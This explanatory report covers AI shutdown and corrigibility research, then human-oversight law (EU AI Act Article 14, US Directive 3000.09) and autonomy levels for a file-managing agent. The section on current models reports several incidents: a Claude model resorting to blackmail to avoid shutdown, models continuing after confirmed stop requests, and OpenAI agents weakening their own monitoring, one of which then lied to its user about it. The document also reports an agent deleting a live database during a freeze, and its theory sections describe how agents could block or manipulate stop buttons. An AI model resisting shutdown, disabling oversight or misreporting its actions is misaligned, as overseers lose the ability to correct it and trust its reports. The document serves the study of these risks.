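With a perfect judge, the agent does best by leaving the off switch alone. If the judge allows the deletion, it must be a good one, and if the judge switches the agent off, the deletion would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring to such a judge, compared with the agent's next best choice, is the smaller of two amounts:

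- *probability that the action is good × average benefit if it is good* (here, 0.8 × 10 = 8)
- *probability that the action is bad × average harm if it is bad* (here, 0.2 × 20 = 4)

The advantage here is therefore 4. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the agent is certain the folder is clutter, it expects 10 whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by asking.

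The coin toss shows why the person's judgement matters. A person whose decisions have nothing to do with the folder's contents is no more useful to the agent than a random power cut. Real overseers are somewhere between that and perfect judgement. The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that testers approved in Anthropic's experiment. Deferring to someone that unreliable gains the agent only about 0.54 over deleting without asking, so the agent does better to bypass the person if the delay loses it more than that. Even if asking causes no loss, the advantage disappears once the person wrongly refuses about 7% of the good deletions.

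Besides letting bad actions through, approval fatigue could therefore give a machine that reasons like the robot in the game less reason to ask for approval.

Sometimes a machine should ignore a person who tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. But an overconfident machine could also ignore a competent manager who tries to stop it. Designers could avoid this by making the machine very uncertain about what people want, but then it would do less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

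The result is also limited because the game involves a single decision and the person is the robot's only source of information. If the agent could check in the finance system whether a contract is still in force, it might do better to disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide for itself. The result also depends on the robot's only aim being the person's benefit, and giving it that aim is a large part of what designers are trying to achieve.

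*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already argued that uncertainty would not be enough, because designers may make a mistake in how the machine should learn what people want. In its deliberately crude example, designers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing their displeasure. The machine is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because by its measure people would be less satisfied if it stopped.

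### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is caught in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. Going outside therefore earns the robot about 0.5 on average, less than it gets for sorting, so it learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do that instead.

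Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as part of its task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns:

- **Q-learning** values a step by its immediate reward plus the value of the *best* next step available. Even if someone halts the robot outside, it gives going outside credit for the box that the robot could have carried. It therefore learns the same lesson as it would have without the interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong call it *safely interruptible*.
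- **Sarsa** uses the next step that the robot *actually* takes. If half of those steps are forced halts, going outside looks worse than sorting boxes. Sarsa is not safely interruptible.

A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the robot updates its estimate using an action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one the person forced on it.

The guarantee for these two rules assumes that the rewards are correct and that the robot can eventually get from any situation to any other. The second assumption fails if, for example, an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a contract. The robot must also keep exploring, so the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it early in training, though the probability that the button works rises towards 1. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but few factories would accept it on a real machine.

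Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense. They left open whether the same is true of all learning methods, including *policy search*, which adjusts a machine's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each step. This gap matters because developers commonly train language models with such methods.

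"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves scheduled stops for later work. If the drive agent must stop at 2 am every night, the company wants it to prepare for the stop rather than act as if it will never happen. At 1:59, the agent should finish moving the current file and not start on another folder.

### Corrigibility

An agent that is merely indifferent to its stop button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling an agent *corrigible* if it at least tolerates people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

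To make the problem precise, they consider an agent that maximises a *utility function*, a formula that gives each outcome a score. They want a formula that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the stop button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It creates sub-agents and successors only if they also obey the button.
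5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

The obvious approach is to give the agent one score for doing its job and another for shutting down after someone presses the button, but the two scores have to balance. Suppose the job is worth 10 points, there is an even chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can give up 1 point either to block the button or to make sure someone presses it.

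| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **9** | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |

If shutting down scores too low, the agent blocks the shutdown button. If shutting down scores too high, the agent gets the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to make people press it.

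*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. If such a system escaped people's control, it would turn itself off rather than harm anyone, and its shutdown would warn people that it had become dangerously capable. The paper argues that the incentive to manipulate people is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

*Utility indifference* is meant to keep the scores equal as circumstances change. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction to its score that makes shutting down worth, on average, as much as the agent expected to score without a press. The agent then shuts down when told to and will not give up any of its score to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues found two problems with the version they analysed.

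First, the agent has no reason to make its sub-agents obey the button. If the drive agent creates ten sub-agents and giving them a working stop command would take one extra second, it will skip the command. The correction compensates the agent for anything that goes wrong after a press, so it loses nothing if the sub-agents keep deleting files.

The other problem is that the agent may arrange to be stopped whenever it gets bad news. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10. Because the correction makes a press worth as much as no press, the agent expects 10 in both cases. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands. An agent like this on the shared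 drive might arrange to shut itself down whenever it had freed too little space.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but that the sub-agent problem would be harder. They also rejected simply penalising deception or interference with the button, since the agent would still have an incentive to look for methods the penalties did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

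Even a formula that met all five conditions would need a definition of "shut down". If the agent is operating heavy machinery on a building site, halting everything at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling what it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley's version has three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise a utility function, but Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Leaving out their technical conditions, they are roughly as follows:

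- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The last theorem is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to do long jobs. An agent that will spend a week reorganising the drive for a better result next month may also spend an hour today protecting itself from being stopped next week.

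The theorems show that an agent that leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions, not that safe agents are impossible. Thornley uses the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution. Thorstad singles out the condition that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so. An agent that respects people's wishes would break this condition, because it would see interference after a request to stop as disobedience.

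Thornley's own proposal drops a different assumption, that the agent can rank most outcomes against each other. It relies on *preferential gaps*. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £100 to the salary, but someone with a preferential gap between being a lawyer and being a musician may still have no preference after the law firm adds £100.

Thorstad explains that the proposal uses such gaps by giving the agent preferences only between courses of events that last the same length of time. The drive agent would prefer freeing 500 gigabytes by 5 pm to freeing 400 by 5 pm, but would have no preference between either of these and stopping at noon with 100 freed. This is meant to leave the agent with no reason to block a stop at noon, however much more it could do in the afternoon.

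Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games, where they collect coins and can make the game last longer. The training rewarded agents for being equally likely to choose each possible game length and for collecting as many coins as they could within the length they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that the new training makes an agent achieve less. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects 100. An agent with the new training chooses each length half the time and collects an average of 50.5. By Cullen and colleagues' measure, it is still perfectly useful because it collects every coin available in whichever game it chooses. They acknowledge that this is not what people normally mean by "useful".

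The objection is strongest when a longer run is harmless and valuable, as when the drive agent could finish its job by working another hour with the manager's permission. When the agent can run longer only by blocking a stop, the design is meant to make it give up the extra coins. The unsolved problem is to train an agent that gives up the gains from blocking a stop while keeping most of the gains from harmless longer runs, in work far more complicated than a grid game.

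*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these ideas. It adds shutdown instructions to a game in which the machine is uncertain about what people want, and requires the machine's preferences about its task to be independent of its preferences about shutting down.

### Evidence from current models

Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models usually stop when told to, but not always. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven newer models obeyed the great majority of stop requests, though none obeyed every one. The least compliant model failed to stop in 11.7% of cases on one set of tasks. Models were generally less likely to stop when they could not check who had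 sent the request.

Some of the reasons the models gave were innocent. A request can look like an attack by an outsider, and a model that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. Some of the models that were best at obeying genuine requests also obeyed many fake ones. Other models continued so they could hand in nearly finished work, or took a warning about a limited budget as a reason to hurry, as a human employee might.

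In the more worrying cases, a model confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, sometimes explaining that the task came first. Many of the models that kept working gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

An agent can also undermine human control without refusing to stop. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

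Both agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, which could be an ordinary misunderstanding. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents tried too hard to complete their tasks. But both had considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them, and one then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

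None of this shows that the agents valued their own survival. An agent that only cares about finishing its task can still be hard to stop, as the argument about fetching coffee predicts. The remedy depends on why an agent carries on. If it doubts who sent the request, the company can give it a way to verify the sender. If it puts the task first, verification will not help, and the manager needs a stop that works without the agent's cooperation, such as removing its access to the drive.

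## Laws that require human oversight

Governments have begun to require human oversight of some automated systems, though for most, a company can still decide whether anyone should be able to understand, override and stop the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of civilian AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the US Defense Department, requires human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons.

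### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Many AI systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services are high-risk, as is AI built into certain regulated products. A system that ranks a company's job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an agent that organizes files on a shared drive probably would not.

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

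| What the overseer must be able to do | For a system that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it handles unusual CVs badly, and notice if it starts rejecting all of them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low ranking may be a mistake |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success or a place in the top fifth |
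| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone whom it ranked last |
| Intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Stop it from sending rejection emails without losing any applications |

The last requirement covers both the stop button and what happens after the system stops. An insulin pump that simply switched off could leave a patient without insulin, so it might have to fall back on a fixed dose or tell the patient to inject by hand.

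The requirement about automation bias is weaker because being aware of a bias does not remove it. When Skitka explained such errors to students beforehand, the students followed fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid but missed just as many events that it failed to announce. A recruiter with similar training might question a strange ranking but still overlook a good applicant the system never showed them.

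In Baum and Laux's terms, these five abilities mostly make the overseer a switch. The recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection, but Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each rejection first. However, EU data protection law separately restricts some fully automated decisions.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 requires approval for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

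The word "separately" matters because a second check helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, especially if the second knows that the first said yes. In Skitka's experiment, students working in pairs made about as many errors as students working alone.

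The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match could lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

### When the duties apply

Article 14 of the Act does not apply yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

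The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics. The Slovenian regulator confirms this date in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish technical standards for the Act. Regulators will presume that a provider that follows the published standards complies with the duties those standards cover.

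### The Spanish regulator's guide

Until the standards are ready, companies can consult a non-binding guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025). The guide draws on a Spanish pilot scheme and uses two invented examples: a system that grants aid to families and a smart insulin pump.

In the aid example, officials would see in plain language how often the system's predictions of social exclusion came true, whether it treated similar families alike, and how it reached each decision. Technicians would get the same information in technical terms. A family that was refused aid would learn why, and what would have led the system to accept its application.

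AESIA recommends countering automation bias with a *forced-error mode*, in which the system deliberately makes mistakes to test whether people notice. The aid system might recommend refusing a family that clearly qualifies, and the office would record whether the official objected. This resembles the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The office would have to make sure no planted refusal reached a real family, and decide beforehand what to do if officials missed most of the planted errors.

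The guide also recommends training everyone who works with the system and then testing what they have learned. Managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors should all take part in governing it.

The insulin pump example shows the limits of these measures. In AESIA's hypothetical case, a faulty sensor misreads a patient's blood sugar, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor checking. AESIA's proposed interface would show doctors whether past doses had worked. That could help a doctor correct the pump's settings, but it would not stop a wrong dose when no doctor is checking. The pump would need its own limit on dose size. AESIA's guide acknowledges that involving a person in every decision is often impossible or undesirable, and calls for stricter checks elsewhere when there is less human oversight.

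### Three categories of weapon

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Whether an operator can stop an attack | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
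| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not necessarily after launch | Approval |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, before damage becomes unacceptable | Supervised autonomy |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Not necessarily | Full autonomy |

A "fire and forget" missile can count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall it, because a person chose its target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

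Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which this distinction becomes unclear. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks. If they do, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets.

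The category also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by Anduril that can carry out a whole mission under supervision. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. A change in procedure could therefore move the drone into a different category.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

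Commanders and operators of these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that select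 and attack targets without further human input.

A commander can exercise judgement before launch. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy radars in a marked area for one hour, after checking that only the enemy has radars there. The directive requires the weapon to keep to a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask for further instructions. But if a civilian ship with a similar radar enters the area after 40 minutes, the commander's judgement will be out of date, and perhaps nobody will be able to correct it.

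Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military can use it. They check its design, testing, operator training and legality. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that fire at objects such as missiles to defend bases or crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify for this exemption, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and must still allow appropriate human judgement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

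Outsiders cannot easily tell how officials interpret "appropriate" in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

### The order to revise the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to its use, but also requires military AI to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

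Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the short deadline. In a letter to the department, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops by mistake.

The deadline fell around September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published on 23 September, still described the existing senior review as current. That is only weak evidence of a delay, since Wood and Hamilton may have written the article some time earlier.

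Wood and Hamilton also identify a problem with retraining AI that faster approval would not solve. Militaries have good reasons to retrain AI on recent battlefield data, but even small changes in training can alter its behaviour, and testing one version can take longer than developing the next. The 2023 directive requires a new review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms take it outside what officials approved. If officials skip that review, their approval may rest on behaviour that has since changed.

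Congress may impose its own rules. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a more detailed Senate version, whose passage was uncertain in mid-2026. A law would be harder to change than the directive. The executive branch can waive or revise the directive without Congress, an expert told Small Wars Journal.

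### The November 2026 talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states. A group of government experts has met since 2016 and was still discussing a draft text in 2025, according to Just Security.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that member states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. It is therefore still undecided whether any future rules will bind states. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* had called for a binding treaty by 2026. Months before the conference, Just Security attributed the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define lethal autonomous weapons.

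Governments also use different terms for the control that people must have. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A state could argue that a decision before launch satisfies NATO's wording. "Meaningful human control" suggests that someone should also be able to influence what happens after launch, but it has no agreed definition either.

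### A capable person, a working control or an earlier judgement

Article 14 and Directive 3000.09 both require capable people and usable controls, but they differ in what people must still be able to do once the machine is running.

| | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| A capable person | Someone who can understand the system, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias | Trained operators and commanders who understand the weapon's limits |
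| A working control | The ability to override the system and stop it safely, as appropriate | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but no general requirement that an operator can stop each attack |
| An earlier judgement | The provider plans oversight before sale, but people must also be able to oversee the system in use | A commander may make the main decision before launch, within limits of time and place |

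The directive also applies the department's ethical principles, under which the department should be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. This does not guarantee that someone can deactivate a system before a particular attack.

Both texts require more than a person's presence. Article 14 says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". Under the other text, before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its controls and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. But neither sets a minimum level of performance, such as the share of mistakes an overseer should catch.

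### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight required. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong.

Green's second argument is that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. If critics complain that an algorithm denies aid unfairly, an agency can reply that an official reviews every decision. The agency may then keep using the system without fixing it, even if the official rarely notices its mistakes.

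The harm this does depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose an aid system wrongly refuses 1,000 families a year and its reviewers catch 14% of the mistakes, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. That leaves 860 wrong refusals. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the reviewers help 140 families. If it would instead have kept a manual process that wrongly refused 400 families a year, the rule has contributed to 460 more wrong refusals by making the system seem safe enough to adopt.

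The first argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people improved on the AI's results when they were better at the task than the AI. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would have a chance to review the agency's case.

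### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

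One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the design had misled them.

The Uber crash in Tempe had a similar legal outcome. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber's decisions about staffing and emergency braking had made a lapse in attention more dangerous.

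Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do, but not who is liable if they fail. In AESIA's guide, the introduction gives final responsibility to people at both the provider and the deployer, but the advice on automation bias gives it to the people who interact with the system. The Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS places responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command", which leaves open how much of it would fall on the operator.

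### What the duties can still achieve

One reply to Green and Elish is that, without a legal duty, companies might not build controls at all. Article 14's first requirements apply to the provider, before there is an overseer who could be blamed. A high-risk system that stopped only when its user typed an exact phrase, as OpenClaw did, would have trouble meeting these requirements.

The duties also give regulators grounds to act against organisations. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of many high-risk duties. It also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An overseer accused of missing a mistake could argue that the company failed to provide a control or adequate training. The SEC similarly penalised Knight Capital for its inadequate controls.

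This reply is convincing about the controls, since an inspector can test whether a stop button works, but weaker about the overseers, who may miss most mistakes even with a good interface and full training. For Article 14, much will depend on the European standards. A draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. If the final version requires only buttons, training and documents, providers could comply without showing that oversight works. Requiring them to plant errors and report how many the overseers catch would produce the evidence that Green wants. A company could also learn from the results that a job was impossible before someone was blamed for failing at it.

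## Choosing how much autonomy to give an AI agent

Article 14 of the AI Act probably does not cover an agent that tidies a shared drive, so the company using it has to decide how much the agent may do alone. Since one level of autonomy rarely suits everything an agent does, the company can choose a level for each kind of action.

### What makes an action safe to delegate

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes rules for how much AI systems may do alone when they write, defend and test software. The rules depend on five properties of an action: how much harm it could do, whether anyone can undo it, how soon it has to happen, how well it can be checked independently, and whether an attacker could influence it.

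Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because a mistake that someone can undo causes no harm beyond the work of undoing it. In 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. A snapshot still held the data. The platform's owner then separated test data from live data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan, none of which depends on the agent obeying a better instruction.

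The harm an action could do depends on how much it affects, which can be hard to see. Chen and colleagues point out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, and that one typed command can do the work of many clicks. On the shared drive, a command that moves one file looks much like one that moves a folder of 40,000 files.

Some actions, unlike clearing old files, are too urgent to wait for approval. If a malicious program is encrypting the company's files, the drive has to block it within seconds, and a manager who needs two minutes to understand the alert would approve the block too late. The company then has to choose between letting the drive act without approval, within limits, and not automating the action.

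If there is time for approval, someone competent has to be available to give it. Ghanem would count a reviewer as oversight only if that person could do the task unaided, saw the relevant evidence and had enough time. The manager may know the marketing folders well but not understand the engineering drawings. The right level of autonomy for the same action can therefore differ between folders, or between a weekday and a Sunday, when the manager may be unavailable.

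An agent may treat what it reads as an instruction, and attackers can exploit this. A document from a supplier could contain hidden text telling the agent to share the contracts folder. An agent that reads more material from outsiders should therefore be able to do less without a check.

### Checks that fail together

A second AI model can check the agent's choices, but it helps much less if both models make the same mistakes. Ghanem measures this with a *coincident-failure ratio*:

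*ratio = share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses*

Suppose the agent wrongly selects 2% of the files it examines, and the checker misses 10% of planted errors. If the checker were no worse at spotting the agent's errors, two files in every 1,000 would be wrongly selected and still pass the check. But if both models mistake the date a file was last changed for the date it was last used, the checker might miss 40% of the agent's errors. The ratio would then be 4, and eight files in every 1,000 would be wrongly selected and pass the check.

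Buying the checker from a different company may not solve this, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public material. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues that combined five AI-written programs by majority vote. This improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

Ordinary software can provide a more independent check. A program that compares file contents can establish whether the contract has a second copy, regardless of either model's output. A person must still decide whether the company needs the contract, because the program cannot determine that.

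### When approval is worth its cost

Even a competent reviewer's time costs money. As with an agent's questions, requiring approval is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36. Thirty seconds of the reviewer's time at $120 an hour costs $1.00, so the review is only just worth doing. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

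| Situation | Average saving from a $1.00 review | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions | $1.36 | Yes |
| The reviewer is tired and catches 5% | $0.50 | No |
| An automated check has already run, and the reviewer stops a further 0.6% | $0.06 | No |
| A recoverable bin cuts the loss to $50 | Less than $0.01 | No |
| The loss is $1 million | $136 | Yes |

The third row reflects the six commands, out of 1,053, that only the testers caught in the same experiment.

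The last row shows a limit of the rule. With $1 million at stake, the review is clearly worth its cost, but a reviewer who misses 86.4% of harmful actions still leaves an average loss of $864 per action. The rule only compares reviewing with not reviewing, so it cannot establish that the action is safe enough to allow. An action this dangerous needs a much better safeguard than a thirty-second review.

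The chance of harm is usually a guess, so it can help to calculate how high it must be for approval to be worth requiring. If a harmful action loses $10,000 and review has a 13.6% chance of catching it, requiring approval saves money when more than about one action in 1,360 is harmful. The company also has to allow for approval fatigue, since a review that barely saves money on its own can make the important ones less effective.

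When an agent takes a large number of actions, checking a sample afterwards may catch more errors than approving every one. Ghanem predicts this but has not tested it, and accepts that the prediction would be wrong if reviewers caught just as many errors when the volume rose.

By a rough calculation, the prediction could hold when reviewers are tired. Approving 1,000 file moves at 30 seconds each takes 500 minutes. In the same time, an auditor who spent three minutes on each file could examine 167 of them. If the auditor noticed 80% of the errors in that sample, they would find about 13% of all the errors, which is far better than a tired reviewer's 5% but no better than the testers' overall 13.6%. An audit happens after the agent has acted, so it suits only actions that someone can still undo.

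### Levels for the shared-drive agent

Ghanem sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action. An action can be fully autonomous only if it could do little harm, can be undone quickly and automatically, is independently checked and has little exposure to attackers. An action that meets all but one of these conditions can run under supervision within preset limits. Serious or irreversible actions need approval, provided there is time for an informed review. If an action is hard to check and could also do serious harm or attract attackers, the machine should only advise.

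These conditions overlap, so a serious, hard-to-check action with plenty of time for review qualifies for both approval and advice. The company would be wise to choose the more cautious one. Ghanem also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "low" or "high", so two companies could follow the same rules and give their agents very different powers.

For the shared drive, the company might settle on these levels:

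| Action | What decides the level | Arrangement | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading file names, sizes and dates | It changes nothing | Full autonomy | The agent cannot send data outside the company |
| Moving files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | Someone can restore them | Full autonomy in ordinary folders | A limit on the number of files, and an audit the same week |
| Deleting files permanently | Nobody can restore them | Approval, one batch at a time | A list of files that have no other copy |
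| Changing who can open a folder | It could expose files or increase the agent's own powers | Assistance | The agent has no permission to make the change |

Ghanem's rules are stricter about the bin. Restoring a file is not automatic, and no independent check can show that nobody needs the file, so the agent could move files to the bin only while someone could stop it. The company could comply by running the agent only during office hours. It could also accept the extra risk for folders where losing a file for a few days would do little harm.

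Permanent deletion may not need an agent, because the bin could empty itself after 30 days. People would have those 30 days to veto a deletion, but the contract would still disappear if nobody checked the bin. Requiring the manager's approval is safer for any file that has no other copy.

The company should judge whether it could reverse the consequences of a permission change, as well as the setting itself. If the agent opens the contracts folder to an outsider for ten minutes, the manager can change the permissions back, but nobody can undo what the outsider has read.

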